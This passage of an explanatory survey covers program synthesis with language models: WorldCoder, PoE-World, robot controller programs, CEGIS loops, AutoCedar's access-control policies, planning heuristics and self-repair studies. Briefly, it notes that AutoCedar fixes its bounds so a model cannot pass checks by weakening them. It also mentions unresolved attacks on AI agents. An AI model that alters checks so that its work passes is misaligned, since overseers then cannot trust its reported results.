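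Ellis has also used language models to write world models, which predict what each action will do. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that writes its world model in Python and revises it as it explores. The program must agree with what the agent has seen so far. It must also be optimistic, meaning that it allows some plan to earn a reward.

Suppose the agent is in a room with a key and a locked door, and the reward is outside. A program in which the door never opens fits everything the agent has seen, but gives it no reason to act. The optimism rule makes the agent write a program in which, say, the key opens the door. If the agent tries the key and the door stays shut, the next program has to account for that failure.

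On simple grid worlds and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error. It also needed less computing than agents that ask a language model what to do at each step. One reason, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that running the finished Python program requires no further calls to the language model. However, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that agents of this kind often need a lot of computing because they repeatedly write, revise and query their simulators.

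WorldCoder puts everything into one program, which is hard to get right in a complicated world. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead combined hundreds of small ones. In a video game, one might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left. Each program gives a probability to every possible next state s, and the system multiplies them:

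P(s) ∝ p₁(s)^θ₁ × p₂(s)^θ₂ × p₃(s)^θ₃ × …

Training adjusts the weights θ so that the combined model fits what the agent has observed. A program with weight 0 has no effect, since any positive number to the power of 0 is 1. The system deletes programs with very low weights, so it can remove one bad rule without rewriting the others.

Ellis and his co-authors tested PoE-World on two Atari games. In Pong, the score is the difference in points when one side reaches 21. Montezuma's Revenge is famously difficult for learning systems, and an agent scores nothing until it reaches a key. PoE-World and WorldCoder each saw a demonstration of less than a minute and then practiced for at most 3,000 steps. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method.

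| Agent | Pong | Pong with three balls and opponents | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge with a new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned much more from little experience, but it lost at Pong, and PPO became far better with enough practice. The 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge are for collecting the first key, which planning achieved in only five of nine attempts on the original layout and four of nine on the new one. The system also relied on software to turn each screen image into a list of objects, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust that software by hand for each game.

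PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder's had fewer than 100, and it let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. Earlier systems for learning world models, including one by Ria Das, Tenenbaum, Solar-Lezama and Zenna Tavares, searched for programs in small languages designed for the purpose, while PoE-World uses ordinary Python. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that asking the language model for simple Python worked much better than asking it for programs with chance built in, probably because its training data contained far more Python. People no longer had to design a special language, but they still had to decide how to represent a game as objects and how to combine the rules.

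World models written as code have since become a wider research topic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls the approach increasingly prominent, partly because researchers can inspect the code and reproduce its results exactly. It covers a system by Lehrach and colleagues in which a language model turns a game's written rules into a Python simulator that a planner can use. *Code World Model* (2026), which cites WorldCoder as earlier work, applies the idea to video. A coding agent keeps track of the world in code, and a trained video model draws it.

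### Inala's programs for robots

Inala became interested in robots after working on more conventional synthesis. In one early project, she synthesized code for logic solvers using numbers of at most three bits, and the code also worked on the 32-bit numbers that the solvers use. In her *Research Statement*, Inala explains that she wanted robots to generalize in the same way, from a few situations to harder ones of the same kind.

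Her example is a car leaving a parallel parking space. The car has to go back and forth, turning a little each time, until it can pull out. A program for this could have three states, as in this simplified version:

| State | What the car does | When it changes state |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | steers toward the road and moves forward | to Leave if the way out is clear; to Back if the car in front is too close |
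| Back | steers the other way and reverses | to Forward when the car behind is too close |
| Leave | drives out into the road | never |

If the car must turn 40 degrees to get out and each round turns it 10 degrees, it needs four rounds. In a tighter space where it can turn only 4 degrees at a time, the same program repeats its loop ten times. A neural network has no such loop built in, and may fail when it has to continue longer than it did in training.

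Such a program is hard to learn because the search has to choose both its structure and exact numbers, such as the steering angle and how close is "too close". SAT solvers are suited to the first kind of choice, and the gradual adjustments used to train networks are suited to the second. Inala, working with Osbert Bastani, Tavares and Solar-Lezama, addressed this by training a teacher and a student in turn. The teacher is a more flexible, network-like version of the program with many more adjustable numbers, which makes it easier to train. The student is the program itself, which learns to imitate the teacher. Training also penalizes the teacher for strategies too different from the student's, so that it doesn't find a solution that no short program could copy.

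In tests on simulated cars and quadcopters, standard deep reinforcement learning did well on the original tasks but failed on the harder versions. Inala's programs succeeded on both. People could also read the programs and edit them after training to change the robot's behaviour.

### Choosing whom to listen to

Inala used a similar method for groups of robots that need to coordinate. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn how much attention each robot should give to each of the others. But every robot must then receive a message from every other robot, which takes 90 messages per step for a group of ten.

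With Yichen Yang, Bastani, Solar-Lezama and others, Inala replaced the attention weights with a short program that chooses whom to listen to. To avoid a collision, for example, a robot may need to hear only from the nearest one in its direction of travel:

```
ahead = [r for r in others if in_my_direction(r)]
listen_to(nearest(ahead))
```

Ten robots would need only ten messages if each listened to one other robot. The transformer first learns to do the task without limits on communication. The training process then searches for a program that closely matches the transformer's behaviour using as few messages as possible. Inala calls the combined system a neurosymbolic transformer. On several planning tasks, it performed about as well as the original transformer while communicating much less.

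These experiments measured performance and did not prove that the robots were safe. A readable program may still cause a collision, and success in a tighter parking space doesn't guarantee success in every space. Inala listed formal verification of such models as future work. Bastani and colleagues had gone further with Viper, a system that turned a neural policy for Pong into a decision tree. They proved that the tree would win under certain assumptions about the opponent. Pong is much simpler than traffic, but the proof is an example of the kind of guarantee that a small program makes possible.

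Inala, Bastani and Solar-Lezama also worked directly on safety by adding a "shield" to robots that work near people. The shield is a simple backup program that can override any controller, including a neural network, when a check while the robot is running shows that the robot's next action could be unsafe. They aimed to prevent only accidents for which the robot would be to blame, and called this safety "modulo fault".

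### From robots to generated code

Inala moved to Microsoft Research, where her staff page lists her as a senior researcher working on AI for code and neurosymbolic learning. One of the first problems she worked on there was how to choose among many programs written by a language model. Running them all is not always useful or safe, because there may be no tests and unknown code can do damage, such as deleting files.

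In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (2022), she and her colleagues trained a network to predict whether a program is correct without running it. They also trained it to predict how a program would fail, for example by looking for an item beyond the end of a list. Ranking programs by these predictions made the first choice correct more often for several code-writing models, including OpenAI's Codex. Unlike the checker in CEGIS, the ranker can't guarantee that a program is correct or produce an input on which it fails. Inala later worked with Solar-Lezama on a study of whether language models can repair their own code.

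## The CEGIS loop in AI that writes code

CEGIS spread beyond Solar-Lezama's students well before language models could write useful code. By 2013, researchers were running the loop with several quite different methods for proposing candidate programs. A language model is another such method, but unlike the earlier ones, it can repeat a mistake after the checker has exposed it. Much of the recent work on the loop tries to compensate for this weakness.

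### A shared loop and a shared format

Sanjit Seshia, one of the inventors of CEGIS, helped adapt the idea to cases where nobody has written a specification. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) relied on an oracle, meaning anything that gives the right output for a given input. It can be a person or an existing program, such as malware whose author deliberately made the code hard to read. The synthesizer looks for two programs that fit the examples so far but give different outputs for some input, then queries the oracle on that input. Suppose the only example is that 2 gives 4. The programs `x + 2`, `x * 2` and `x * x` all fit, but on 3 they give 5, 6 and 9, so one more answer is enough to choose among them. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) later treated CEGIS as one of a family of methods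 that query an oracle.

Synthesizers were still hard to compare because each had its own input language. In 2013, *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik, Seshia, Singh, Solar-Lezama and five others, proposed a common format called SyGuS. A SyGuS problem consists of a formula for what a function must do and a grammar for the expressions it may use. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y, the formula requires that the result be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them.

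Alur and colleagues tried three solvers on the same problems. All three used CEGIS, but one guessed by going through expressions in order of size, one used a logic solver, and one made random edits. This is how the first of them found the larger of two numbers:

| Proposal | Counterexample (x, y) | Proposal's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
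| x + y | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none | always right | |

The proposal `1` gives the right answer on the first two counterexamples. The solver tried about 200 expressions but sent only five to the checker, because it discarded any that failed on a stored counterexample.

This solver was the fastest on nearly all the problems. The logic-based solver failed on 29 of 57 bit-manipulation problems, but Sketch, whose solver is more specialized, failed on only 11. Sketch was also the best at synthesizing a search through a sorted list. Alur and colleagues planned a SyGuS solver competition, which ran until 2019.

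### When a language model makes the guesses

In the run above, the solver could not have proposed `x` twice, because `x` fails on the first counterexample. A language model receives the counterexamples in its prompt, but its next program may still fail on them. The model also can't establish, as a solver can, that a problem has no solution, because it may have missed one that exists.

Models often repeat themselves when they get no feedback. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) repeatedly gave Qwen, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the same problems without telling it what was wrong with its answers. On a set of problems about distributed protocols, only 7,326 of its 16,824 answers were distinct. On one problem about recursive functions, it gave only two distinct answers in 516 attempts.

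In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had models infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. After each guess, a checker returned strings that the pattern misclassified. The models sometimes proposed patterns that contradicted counterexamples already in their prompts, so the system tested each new pattern on all earlier counterexamples and sent it back to the model if it failed. Without this step, success on patterns of medium difficulty fell from 86% to 67%.

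On the hardest group of simple patterns, models succeeded 3% of the time with randomly chosen examples, 24% with counterexamples, and 38% with the full system. Liu and colleagues also found that a counterexample representing many strings was often much more useful than a single string. For example, `S[0-9]#run` represents every string made up of S, any digit and then #run.

### AutoCedar

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe a system designed with this weakness in mind. It turns written requirements into access-control policies, which determine who may do what in an application. The policies are in Cedar, a language from Amazon. In one example, a musician shares an album through an app, and the rules for downloading a track amount to this:

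```
permit if the user is in the album's band
permit if the user is the producer
forbid if the track is under embargo
```

AutoCedar settles what the policy must do before the model writes it. A model breaks the requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer (a person or another model) approves them one at a time. AutoCedar uses the approved conditions to calculate a "floor" of requests that the policy must allow and a "ceiling" that it must not exceed. Both bounds then stay fixed, so the model can't pass the checks by weakening the bounds.

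Cedar's analysis tool compares the policy with the floor and ceiling on every possible request. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule as a test, the tool found a request in which a producer downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar put the request in a message with an instruction to tighten the policy. Every new policy has to pass all the checks again, so the checks catch old mistakes that reappear. AutoCedar also warns the model when it is repeating itself, and stops after 20 attempts by default.

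With ready-made checks for 221 tasks, both GPT-5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every task, in 1.67 and 2.51 attempts on average. Vatsa and colleagues then varied what GPT-5.5 received on 100 of the tasks:

| What the model received | Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Average violations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and vocabulary | 1 | 85 | 15.58 |
| The same, plus the checks | 1 | 84 | 0.27 |
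| Unprocessed feedback from Cedar's tools | 20 | 94 | 0.10 |
| AutoCedar's full feedback | 20 | 100 | 0 |

When the model was given the checks in advance, its failed policies were much less wrong, and the loop then repaired most of them. The evidence that AutoCedar's extra guidance helps is weaker, since it comes from the last six tasks.

A policy can pass its checks and still not be what was intended. On 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent one in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three of its 22 failures were unfinished runs. In the other 19, the policy passed every check, but the floor or ceiling was wrong. Vatsa and colleagues argue that people should concentrate their review here, though they haven't tested how well human reviewers would catch such errors.

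### Counterexamples instead of scores

Many systems that write programs with language models judge each program by a score, such as the number of tests it passes. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) gave the model counterexamples instead. In planning, a computer finds a series of actions that reaches a goal. The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a heuristic, a Python function that estimates how far a situation is from the goal. If the heuristic is good enough, the planner can skip search and keep taking steps that lower the estimate. The checker looks for a situation in which no step lowers the estimate, and returns that situation with the estimates for every possible next step.

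Suppose block A is on B, block C is on D, and the goal is to swap A and C. An early heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, for an estimate of 4. Picking up C completed one of those actions, but the heuristic then added 2 because A was in C's place, so the estimate rose to 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. Picking up A had the same effect, so every move seemed to lead away from the goal. The repaired heuristic counts the obstruction from the start, so its estimate falls from 6 to 5 after the first pickup.

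Pereira and colleagues used ten kinds of problem from a 2023 planning competition, with 90 test problems of each kind. The test problems were generally much larger than the training problems. Their main baseline came from their own earlier study, in which a model wrote 25 heuristics independently and the researchers kept the one that did best on the training problems.

| Heuristic | Solved with search | Solved without search |
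|---|---|---|
| FF, a standard heuristic | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 | 573 | 430 |
| Repair loop with performance feedback | 572.7 | 412.3 |
| Repair loop with counterexamples | not reported | 623.3 |

(The figures for the repair loops are averages over three runs, out of 900 problems.) The counterexample loop needed 3.4 heuristics on average instead of 25. It could also reject a bad heuristic at the first counterexample, so evaluation took about 11 minutes for each kind of problem, compared with 206 hours of processor time in the earlier study.

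These are large savings, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the counterexamples, because the loops also had different goals. The goal with performance feedback was a heuristic that solved more problems with search, while the goal in the other loop was one that never got stuck. The gains were also uneven. On block-stacking problems, the best of 25 heuristics solved all 90 without search, while the counterexample loop solved 77.

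Pereira and colleagues write that CEGIS "has seen little use with LLMs". That is fair if CEGIS means using a formal checker that returns concrete failures, but this use was already growing. Susmit Jha, the first author of the 2010 oracle paper, co-wrote a paper on CEGIS with language models in 2023, and the regular-expression study and AutoCedar both appeared within about two months of the planning study. Letting a model try again after a failed test was already popular by 2023, when Inala and Solar-Lezama helped examine whether it was worth the extra computation.

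### Is it better to repair or start again?

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing a failed program with writing a new one from scratch. They gave Python problems to Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When a program failed its tests, the model received an error message or an input that had produced the wrong output. It then explained the mistake and revised the program.

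A model that writes 10 programs and repairs each once has produced 20 programs, so the researchers compared it with a model that wrote 20 independent programs. On the harder of two benchmarks, GPT-4's success rate was 5% higher with repair. When GPT-4 wrote only two programs and repaired each ten times, its success rate was 3% lower than with 22 independent attempts. Starting with more programs made it more likely that one was nearly right. Across the models, repair often helped only modestly and sometimes not at all, though GPT-3.5 improved by up to 34% on the hardest problems.

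The models' explanations of their own errors were the weak point. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. With these explanations, 53% of GPT-4's repairs worked, compared with 33% when it used its own. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of the 80 that people wrote. A failing input was often not enough to repair the program, because the model also had to work out the cause.

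Later results fit this finding. AutoCedar gives the model part of the explanation by telling it which way to change the policy. In the regular-expression study, proposing ten patterns per round and keeping the best did no better than proposing one, which suggests that more guesses are a poor substitute for better feedback. The planning loop beat 25 independent attempts and cost much less. But none of these studies repeats the original comparison with current models. AutoCedar's full loop cost 3.6 times as much as a single attempt with the same checks, and Vatsa and colleagues didn't test how many tasks fresh attempts would have solved for the same money.

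### Models against symbolic synthesizers

Egolf and colleagues also compared language models with the best symbolic tools for four kinds of synthesis:

| Problems | Total | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers specified in temporal logic | 433 | 396 | 229 | 50 |
| SyGuS | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 |

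GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while Qwen could keep trying for 10 or 15 minutes. For the controllers, the table gives each model's better result from two output formats. GPT-5 outperformed cvc5, the successor to the solver that won most of the last competition, on SyGuS. The symbolic tools were far better at controllers, and faster than GPT-5 on average in every category. Neither model received counterexamples, and stronger models have appeared since, so the results probably understate what a current model could do inside a CEGIS loop.

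The two approaches can also work together. Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, used a language model's word-by-word probabilities to decide which programs a symbolic search should try first. Suppose the task is to insert x into a list, and an unfinished program already returns an empty list when the input is empty. The result must contain x, so the search immediately drops the program and every possible completion of it. A stored counterexample again rules out every program that fails on it, which doesn't happen when a language model works alone. The combined system solved 30 of 32 problems with a version of Qwen that solved none by itself, while the best search without a model solved 22.

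### What passing a check establishes

These systems all accept a program once it passes a check, but what a pass shows depends on the check. Tests cover only selected inputs, so a program that passed the benchmark's tests in the self-repair study might still have failed on other inputs.

Bounded checking covers every case up to a limit. Sketch tried all integers from 0 to 8, and Egolf and colleagues checked protocols with a fixed number of machines. The planning study's checker came close to this. It could follow every improving path through a small training problem, but it accepted the heuristic if it found no failure within 30 seconds. On the test problems, the planner got stuck in only one of 2,700 runs, but about 830 others ran out of time, and some of those might have got stuck later.

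A proof covers every case the specification describes. AutoCedar's tool provides one for all the requests its policies cover, and LLMLift's prover does the same for translated code. Egolf and Tripakis's system first looked for counterexamples, then tried to prove the remaining programs correct. It proved 17 of the 30 automatically, and the other 13 needed manual proofs.

Verification has traditionally been laborious because people wrote the proofs by hand. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (October 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Some of these proofs are bounded, covering all inputs up to a set size. The project is evidence that verification is becoming less laborious, but it has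 no evident connection to Solar-Lezama's work.

### Solar-Lezama's recent views

In *Training the Next Generation of Computer Scientists with MIT Professor Armando Solar-Lezama*, Woods (2026) quotes him as saying that models will get "way better at anything that can be quickly and easily checked". Solar-Lezama expects the fastest improvement on these tasks because developers can readily train a model when they can tell at once whether an answer is right. Introductory courses have also concentrated on such tasks, because teachers need to grade many students quickly, and Autograder was built for these exercises. Solar-Lezama now wants courses to put more weight on design and judgment, but he still thinks students need to know the basics well enough to recognize when a model is wrong.

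*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote with Ellis and others, had already covered some of this. It pointed out that many popular benchmarks test single functions with difficult logic, while much of a programmer's work is different. Refactoring, for example, means rewriting working code to make it easier to maintain. Tests can show that the program still works, but not that it has become clearer. Gu and colleagues thought AI could eventually take over most routine development, leaving people to decide what to build and which compromises to accept.

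Solar-Lezama is more cautious about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In a podcast summarized by MIT CSAIL, he warned that developers have patched the simple attacks on agents but major vulnerabilities remain. He advised organizations not to use agents in high-stakes settings until they understand those risks.
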